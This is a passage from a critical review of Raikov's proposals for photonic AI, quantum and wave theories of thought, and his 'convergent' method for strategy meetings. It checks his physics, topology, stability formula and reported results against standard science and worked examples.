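Raikov's proposals for optical computing are closer to engineering. In *Cognitive Modelling Quality Rising by Applying Quantum and Optical Semantic Approaches* (2018), Raikov argues that neither a classical nor a quantum computer can provide cognitive semantics, because both represent data discretely. He sets out the architecture of an optical processor as an alternative. His claim about quantum computers is only partly right, because a qubit's state depends on weights that vary continuously, although a measurement returns 0 or 1. In the book, Raikov concedes that replacing discrete data with continuous light is "not absolute", since light also behaves as particles.

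The argument against digital data rests on the imperfect conversion of continuous signals into numbers. The sampling theorem states that a signal with no frequencies above some limit B can be reconstructed exactly from more than 2B samples per second. Real converters fall short of this. Raikov (2026), in *Architecture of full-analogue photonic AI for non-standard problem solving*, lists the reasons: high frequencies appear as low ones unless a filter removes them, each sample has a finite number of bits and takes time to record, the clock is imperfect, and the reconstruction adds further error.

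These errors are real, but analogue devices have errors too. Light arrives as photons, and a beam that delivers a million of them on average fluctuates by about a thousand, or 0.1 percent. By Claude Shannon's formula, one noisy reading carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits of information, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. In this example the ratio is a million, which gives about ten bits. A 16-bit converter divides the scale much more finely than that, so the extra detail in the continuous signal is mostly noise.

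Raikov's strongest point concerns frequencies too high for any analogue-to-digital converter to sample. He estimates that analogue optics could extend the detectable range by seven to nine orders of magnitude. This could matter for a telescope, but it matters much less for thoughts, as far as anyone has measured them. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and laboratories routinely record impulses at around 30,000 samples a second. Continuity alone does not produce feeling either, since a slide rule, which is continuous, does not feel more than a digital pocket calculator.

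Since the book, Raikov has made optical AI his main project. The Institute of the Information Society announced his 2024 book *Photonic Artificial Intelligence* by writing that the technology could "almost zero out" learning time and help AI systems consider feelings and "transcendental states" (IIS, 2024). In 2025, he and three colleagues obtained a United States patent for an image-recognition device.

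The design in Raikov's 2026 article has three parts. The first creates a translucent plate whose cells each hold a training image. The second shines a laser through all the cells at once, combines the images optically and stores the result at a single point in a holographic memory. In the third, light from a camera or telescope falls on this memory, and detectors show which stored class of images responds most brightly. The output is a class label, which is denotative semantics by Raikov's definition. The design does not explain how a council member's unease would enter the system.

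The machine does not exist yet, and Raikov describes the project as conceptual. The obstacles he names are noise, distortion and the lack of a suitable material for the memory. He estimates that the analogue memory could hold at most about 100 faces per square millimeter, compared with about 166 in practice for a digital hologram with error correction. In slides from March, Raikov (2026) puts the project at readiness level 2 to 3 on a nine-step scale, and plans to spend two years on a prototype and another two and a half on a fully analogue version. He lists "instant learning time" and coverage of cognitive semantics among the machine's benefits. The slides also include a 2026 paper he co-wrote on a more conventional project, an optical chip that multiplies large matrices.

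Other groups have built working hardware with more modest aims. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, addresses the energy demands of digital computing. According to Raikov, their machine handles up to 4,096 weights at 9-bit precision and relies on a separate digital system for training. At Samara University, a team under Roman Skidanov built a prototype in 2024 in which light crosses an optical neural network in nanoseconds, but the sensor takes a few milliseconds to register the result. As Raikov's slides emphasize, a lens can perform in one pass a transformation that takes a digital computer millions of operations, but the time needed to read the result can cancel much of the gain.

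### Quantum and wave theories of the brain

In the 2018 Russian paper, Raikov goes beyond analogy and allows that thinking might involve microtubules (the protein tubes that give a cell its structure), all four fundamental forces, and entanglement with distant matter. He also compares the brain to a tuned array of antennas. He notes that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons but about 10²⁶ atoms, and concludes that the sets needed to interpret mental meaning must be tens of orders of magnitude larger than those for denotative meaning. However, the two figures differ by only 15 orders of magnitude. The number of atoms also does not show that their individual states carry meaning, since an ordinary brick has about 10²⁶ atoms too.

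The idea that microtubules play a role in thought comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, who proposed in the 1990s that coordinated collapses of quantum states in microtubules produce consciousness. Penrose also argues that no algorithm can reproduce human mathematical insight. A digital computer can simulate standard quantum theory, if only very slowly, so he postulates a new kind of collapse that involves gravity and that no computer could reproduce. Raikov needs something equally radical if quantum effects are to put thought beyond formal description. In 2020, physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported that they had not found the faint radiation that a simple version of gravitational collapse should emit.

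Quantum states in the brain would also have to last long enough to affect thought. Contact with surrounding molecules quickly destroys a superposition, which is called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that decoherence in the brain would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neural and thought processes take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed a separation of 24 nanometers between the superposed states, millions of times larger than their theory requires. They estimated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still too short, and suggested that ordered water and charged layers around the microtubules could extend it further. Nobody has shown that this happens in a living brain.

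Defenders of the theory can now cite some experimental results. In 2024 Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that stabilizes microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anesthetic gas. Wiest argued in a 2025 article that this and other findings support a quantum basis for consciousness. The experiment is good evidence that microtubules affect anesthesia. But microtubules carry materials around the cell, and the drug could act through that function, so the delay does not show that a quantum state is involved.

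The wave chapters start from a better-established fact, that low-frequency signals leave the brain. Raikov (2021), in *Wave of Consciousness*, compares consciousness to a physical field and treats these signals as communication, rather like speech. The brain's magnetic field just outside the head is about 10⁻¹³ tesla, hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, and researchers usually need a shielded room to record it. There is no good evidence that another brain can read it.

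In *Quantization of Thought*, Raikov (2021) reasons that if a wave characterizes a thought, the thought can be quantized. But quantization is informative only when the wave occurs in a physical system whose quantum effects are large enough to notice. Quantum theory adds nothing, for example, to an account of the wave that spectators make by standing up in turn around a stadium.

The weakest literal claim, in the brainstorming chapter, concerns gas-discharge plasma in people's cells. Raikov wants AI to consider this plasma's "negative resistance", meaning that over part of its range the voltage falls as the current rises. Such plasma forms in a neon sign, where a voltage strips electrons from gas atoms and the gas glows. Cells contain salty water and no glowing gas. Kozyreva (2022), in *Plasma medicine*, describes the low-temperature plasma used in medicine as a partially ionized gas at about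 40°C, which therapists apply to patients from outside.

The chapter's abstract gives no source for the claim, and a search in English found none, though one may exist in Russian. The claim may come from Kirlian photography, a Soviet technique that uses high voltage to create a discharge around a fingertip, but that discharge is in the air. Nerve membranes do show negative resistance as their sodium channels open, and the 1952 Hodgkin-Huxley equations account for this without plasma.

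### The interferometer test

Raikov's proposed test of his field model of consciousness relies on the sensitivity of interferometers. Two waves of equal strength cancel when one lags the other by half a wavelength, so even a tiny disturbance in the path of one wave becomes visible.

A detection alone would be weak evidence. Since the early 1970s, researchers have recorded the brain's magnetic field with superconducting quantum interference devices, which are a kind of interferometer, and ordinary electric currents in neurons explain these recordings. Outside signals can also affect thoughts and movements. For example, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex can make a finger twitch. The test therefore needs a prediction that does not also follow from the electrical account of neurons, including the signal's frequency and smallest expected size.

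Volunteers could then alternate between rest and difficult puzzles in random order, while analysts who did not know the order looked for the predicted shift. The experimenters would have to control for heat, breath, movement and the known magnetic field. If a sufficiently sensitive instrument repeatedly found no shift, or if the shift vanished under these controls, the result would count against the quantum-wave model. Without a stated minimum size for the shift, Raikov could always answer that it was too weak to detect.

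Neither his January 2026 article nor his March slides report a result from such a test. The article proposes a different experiment, which develops an idea from the book. Raikov (2021) argues in *Light Thought* that AI's cognitive semantics should take account of the incomplete information that light brings from space, including information about the origin of the Universe. In the new experiment, he would collect single photons from two stars, select those with matching energy, polarization and other known properties, and pass each group through a double slit. A difference between the two interference patterns might indicate that photons have an internal structure that records their source.

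He admits that nobody yet has a filter good enough to select such photons. This gap is serious because a slight mismatch in wavelength would also make the patterns differ. According to the derivation in the same article, photons have no internal structure, and he assumes such structure only as a thought experiment. Even a clear difference between the two stars' patterns would be a discovery about light and would not show whether thoughts are waves.

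## The method for group decisions and its evidence

The practical successes Raikov reports come mainly from a method for running strategy meetings, which he calls the convergent approach and had used for years before the book. In many meetings, people keep producing ideas that do not fit together. Raikov designed the method's rules to make such discussions converge on a goal, even one the group cannot yet state exactly. *Convergent Cognitype for Speeding-up the Strategic Conversation* (Raikov, 2008) describes the setting as a "situation center", a room with screens, microphones, keyboards and a moderator. Between 5 and 35 people usually take part, and they can all be senior managers who know how the organization works.

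### From goals to actions

A city that wants a tourism plan would start with a three-level tree of goals. The main goal might be more visitors, with a better reputation abroad as an external goal and better-trained guides as an internal one. The participants then rank the goals, for example with Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, in which they compare goals two at a time and a calculation turns their judgments into weights. If they consider one of two goals three times as important as the other, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

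Next they list the city's strengths and weaknesses and the opportunities and threats it faces, and reduce the list to a limited number of factors with clearly separate meanings. For instance, "transport" and "airport access" overlap, so the group would have to merge them or redefine them to remove the overlap. The factors become the nodes of a cognitive model, a graph with weighted arrows like the earlier one for a city's housing problem. Such models developed independently of Raikov. The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized cognitive maps in the 1970s, and Bart Kosko gave them graded weights in 1986.

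The group can use the model to forecast what an action would lead to (the direct problem) or to work back from a goal (the inverse problem). Raikov uses a genetic algorithm for the inverse problem. It starts with a set of candidate plans, scores each by how close its forecast comes to the goal, combines and randomly alters the best ones, and repeats. *Convergent decision support system with genetic algorithms and cognitive simulation* (Raikov and Panfilov, 2013) describes a cloud service for the method.

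A small invented model illustrates the difficulty. Let t be the change in transport and h the change in hotels, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and let the change in visitor numbers be

v = 0.5t + 0.4h

Each plan produces one forecast, but several plans can reach the same target. The city can reach v = 0.2 by raising only transport by 0.4, by raising only hotels by 0.5, or by raising both, for example with t = 0.2 and h = 0.25. A genetic algorithm that scores plans only by their distance from the target could return any of these. No plan can reach a target of 1, because v cannot exceed 0.9.

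Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it may have no solution or several, or if a tiny change in the data can change the solution completely. The last defect appears if the city adds a second goal, tourist spending, with s = 0.5t + 0.41h. At most one plan then meets any pair of targets. For v = 0.2 and s = 0.2, that plan is to improve transport alone, with t = 0.4. If the city raises the spending target to 0.205, the plan switches to hotels alone, with h = 0.5. Experts could not estimate the weights precisely enough to choose between these plans.

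One remedy is to add a preference, such as one for the least total effort. With effort measured as t² + h², the original target of v = 0.2 has a single best plan, t ≈ 0.24 and h ≈ 0.20, and small changes in the target shift that plan only slightly. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Tikhonov developed this kind of remedy, called regularization, in the 1960s. Ordinary algebra can solve a model this simple, so a genetic algorithm is unnecessary. The algorithm becomes more useful when the order of the actions matters, as Raikov thinks it does.

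### What the topological conditions guarantee

Raikov tries to deal with ill-posed problems through topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and continuity without having to measure distances. This appeals to him because nobody can measure the distance between two ideas. Raikov (2021), in *Purposefulness of Thought*, the book's eighteenth chapter, treats concepts as points and sets in such spaces, and argues that "special structural conditions" help people to think towards a goal. He states the conditions in *Accelerating Decision-Making in Transport Emergency with Artificial Intelligence*, where an operator A leads from a space X of participants and means to a space Y of goals:

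- X is compact. Whenever a collection of open regions covers X, a finite number of those regions is enough to cover it. A line segment with its endpoints is compact, and an endless line is not.
- X and Y are Hausdorff spaces. Any two different points lie in open regions that do not overlap.
- The graph of A is closed. Roughly, if a series of plans gets ever closer to plan x while their results get ever closer to y, then x itself leads to y.

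The conditions come from a theorem that Tikhonov used as the basis for his early work on ill-posed problems. Under this theorem, a one-to-one continuous map from a compact space to a Hausdorff space has a continuous inverse. One-to-one here means that different plans never give the same result. Ivanov (1969), in *Incorrect Problems in Topological Spaces*, extended the theorem to maps with a closed graph. Raikov also refers to "the Tychonoff theorem", but that name usually means a different result by the same mathematician, about products of compact spaces.

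Raikov has been inconsistent about whether the conditions are sufficient. In the emergency paper he calls them "necessary (but not sufficient)". In May 2022 Raikov and Pirani wrote that the convergent approach creates "necessary and sufficient" conditions for purposeful decisions. By December, in *Contradiction of modern and social-humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Raikov and Pirani, 2022), they claimed only that it creates necessary conditions.

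None of these descriptions fits the theorem. The conditions are not necessary for a stable inverse, because y = 2x on an infinite line has the stable inverse x = y/2, although the line is not compact. They are not sufficient either, since the tourism model with one goal meets all three and still has many solutions. They guarantee a continuous inverse only if A is also one-to-one, which is rarely true of real plans because a city can usually reach the same result in several ways.

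Even a continuous inverse may help little in practice. The tourism model with two goals is one-to-one, so Tikhonov's result applies to it. But finding h means multiplying the difference between the two targets by 100, so a change of 0.005 was enough to replace one plan with another.

In 2008 Raikov used what he called a "metaphor" to get from the mathematics to his meeting rules. Among other things, he told groups to separate goals, resources and actions, and to divide their means into a finite number of parts. Compactness neither requires such a division nor follows from it. For example, an endless line cut into two halves is still not compact. Any finite list of distinct options meets all three conditions, so they cannot be used to distinguish a good list from a bad one.

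The rules make sense for a simpler reason, which is that no group could discuss every possible link among 70 factors in a day. Seventy factors can have 4,830 one-way links between them, while 15 can have only 210.

### The balance of order and chaos

Raikov also wants a meeting to combine order with some disorder. Raikov (2021), in *Purposeful Chaos*, describes thought as chaotic until a person puts it into words, and mentions a "special formula" for balancing its chaotic and logical elements. His 2008 paper has a formula with a similar purpose:

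dV/dt = P·P′ + (S_int − S_exch)(S′_int − S′_exch) < 0

P is the level of order, such as plans and schedules. S_int is the disorder inside the organization, S_exch is the chaotic information that arrives from outside, and a prime marks a rate of change. V is a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system settles. If V keeps falling, the system approaches a resting state, as a ball in a bowl loses energy and stops at the bottom.

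Working backwards from the formula gives V = ½P² + ½(S_int − S_exch)², apart from a constant. V is lowest when internal and external disorder match and P is zero. The first condition fits Raikov's advice to keep a discussion open to outside information, but the second means that the most stable meeting would have no order at all. For example, suppose P is 2 and rises by 0.3 an hour, while internal disorder exceeds external disorder by 2 and the gap closes by 0.2 an hour. Then dV/dt = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the meeting counts as unstable because it is becoming more orderly.

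The formula would make more sense if P measured the distance from a desired level of order. But Raikov gives no procedure for measuring any of the quantities in it, so a moderator can take from it only the general advice to avoid both a rigid schedule and an endless chat.

In *Dissipative Thought*, Raikov (2021) looks for ways to keep the "divergence" of chaotic thinking at zero or below. Divergence here measures whether a small cloud of possible states expands or shrinks over time. A negative value does not guarantee stability. For example, Edward Lorenz's equations for moving air, the best-known example of chaos, have a divergence of about −13.7 with their usual settings, yet tiny differences at the start soon lead to very different paths.

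### Reported results

The emergency paper contains the figures for meetings and for finding factors in documents. Raikov and Pirani report the risk assessments, and *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation* gives the accuracy for building whole models.

| Application | Reported result | Comparison given |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic meetings | 4–5 times shorter; four days cut to one day or four hours | Meetings that did not meet the method's conditions |
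| Moscow tourism plan | 35 brainstorming sessions; about 70 factors reduced to 15; four hours | None |
| Manufacturers' strategic risks | 24 parameters; assessment in 1–2 hours; first proposals in under a week | None |
| Finding a model's factors in documents | 93% accuracy on 4,868 documents | Samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 documents |
| Building a whole model automatically | 33% accuracy | None |

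The only outcome Raikov reports for the meetings is time. He does not say how many meetings he compared, whether they dealt with similar problems, or who decided which groups would use the method. A cut from four eight-hour days to four hours would be an eightfold reduction, so the figures in the first row probably describe different meetings.

The organizers also partly decide the meeting's length in advance. In 2008 Raikov was already telling them to plan four to eight hours of discussion within one to three days, and he noted that answers to the moderator could be as short as five to seven words. Such a meeting will almost certainly be shorter than an open-ended one, but that does not mean it leads to better decisions. Raikov could have checked whether decisions improved by asking, for instance, whether participants still supported the plan a year later.

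In the Moscow case, the group had four hours. Considering all 210 possible links between 15 factors would have allowed just over a minute for each, with no time left for the goals or the brainstorming. The participants must have passed over most links quickly or relied on earlier preparation. Raikov says the 35 sessions ran at the same time, which probably helped. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found in 1987 that people in brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas largely because they have to wait for one another to finish speaking. Raikov does not report whether tourism later developed as the model predicted, and the 2020 pandemic would have made that comparison difficult.

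The 93 percent accuracy is for finding factors, which is much easier than making a good decision. Its significance depends on how many factors the neural network had to choose from and how common each was, which Raikov doesn't report. If one factor accounted for 90 percent of the cases, a program that always named it would score 90 percent. A complete model also needs arrows and weights, for which the accuracy was only 33 percent in work from 2022. Raikov and his co-authors attribute this partly to having too little training data. They expect language models to improve on this, and current ones very probably would. But their evidence is that language models could answer questions about optical materials, which is a different task.

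Raikov also intended the method for emergencies, but he had not yet used it in one. He concedes that a four-hour meeting is far too long in such cases, since doctors speak of a "golden hour" after a serious injury. His statement that a group could build a model in minutes is a projection.

All these figures come from Raikov and his co-authors, not from independent replications. He also lists organizations that adopted strategies prepared with the method, including an oil company and a bearing factory. Repeated use by large organizations suggests that managers found the meetings worthwhile, though a skilled moderator and a short agenda might have satisfied them just as well. To test whether the rules themselves help, researchers could randomly assign comparable groups to Raikov's rules or an ordinary agenda, with the same problem, moderator and time limit. Judges who did not know which groups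 had used the rules could then rate the plans.

The reported results do not depend on the book's physics. In the last chapter, Raikov writes that creating cognitive semantics speeds up group decisions, but he adds that the "special convergent structuring of information" helps to achieve this. A group can follow the structuring rules with pen and paper. In *Post-Non-Classical Artificial Intelligence and its Pioneer Practical Applications*, Raikov (2019) concedes that there are "as yet no methods" for using the potential of cognitive semantics, although he had been running strategy meetings for decades by then. The 2008 paper proposes an uncertainty relation for the participants' wishes, ΔE·Δt ≥ r, where E is a wish's "energy" and t its time. Raikov gives no value for r, and a moderator can draw up a tree of goals without one.

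### From meetings to machines and language models

In their May 2022 article, Raikov and Pirani combine the method with Pirani's work on networks of simple machines. They build these networks from "holons", units that are both complete in themselves and parts of something larger. Their example is a thermostat that receives a signal it cannot interpret, perhaps from a broken sensor. The thermostat passes the problem to a higher level of the system, which rewrites the thermostat's program so that it waits for maintenance.

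A computer that supports a meeting could sensibly ask for help when its model fails to handle something unexpected. But the thermostat exists only as diagrams and control equations. Raikov and Pirani say their software architecture still lacks a suitable implementation of the database model it relies on, and they leave the joint experiments to future work.

The 2024 paper applies the topological conditions to language models. Explaining a model's answer means working back from it to the reasons, which is again an inverse problem. Raikov and his co-authors want the data to form a Hausdorff space, the knowledge about resources to be compact, and the language model to act as an operator with a closed graph. The missing one-to-one requirement is an even greater problem here than in a meeting, because a language model can answer "yes" to millions of questions for many different reasons, and the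 answer alone does not identify the reason.

The main example Raikov and his co-authors give is a simulation of an imaginary chatbot company over 100 days. It starts from a causal loop diagram, which shows how changes reinforce or dampen one another. Two elements of the diagram represent influences that nobody can define but whose effects are measurable. The number of buyers grows when the chatbot helps write its own new features and advertises them. They suppose that an AI system would discover the simulation's equations, but this is part of the thought experiment. The equations treat the two indefinable influences as ordinary quantities that a digital computer can handle, as statisticians do when they include unknown causes in their models.

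They write that they had applied the approach only "in fragments" to regional development planning, with models of 12 to 20 factors and experts in control. They report no test of whether the resulting explanations helped anyone understand a language model or predict its answers.

They also used the convergent approach and language models to look for protein-based materials for the holographic memory in Raikov's planned optical computer. Success would be easier to judge here than in a strategy meeting, because a laboratory can measure how a material changes the angle or wavelength of light. The research was still under way in 2024.
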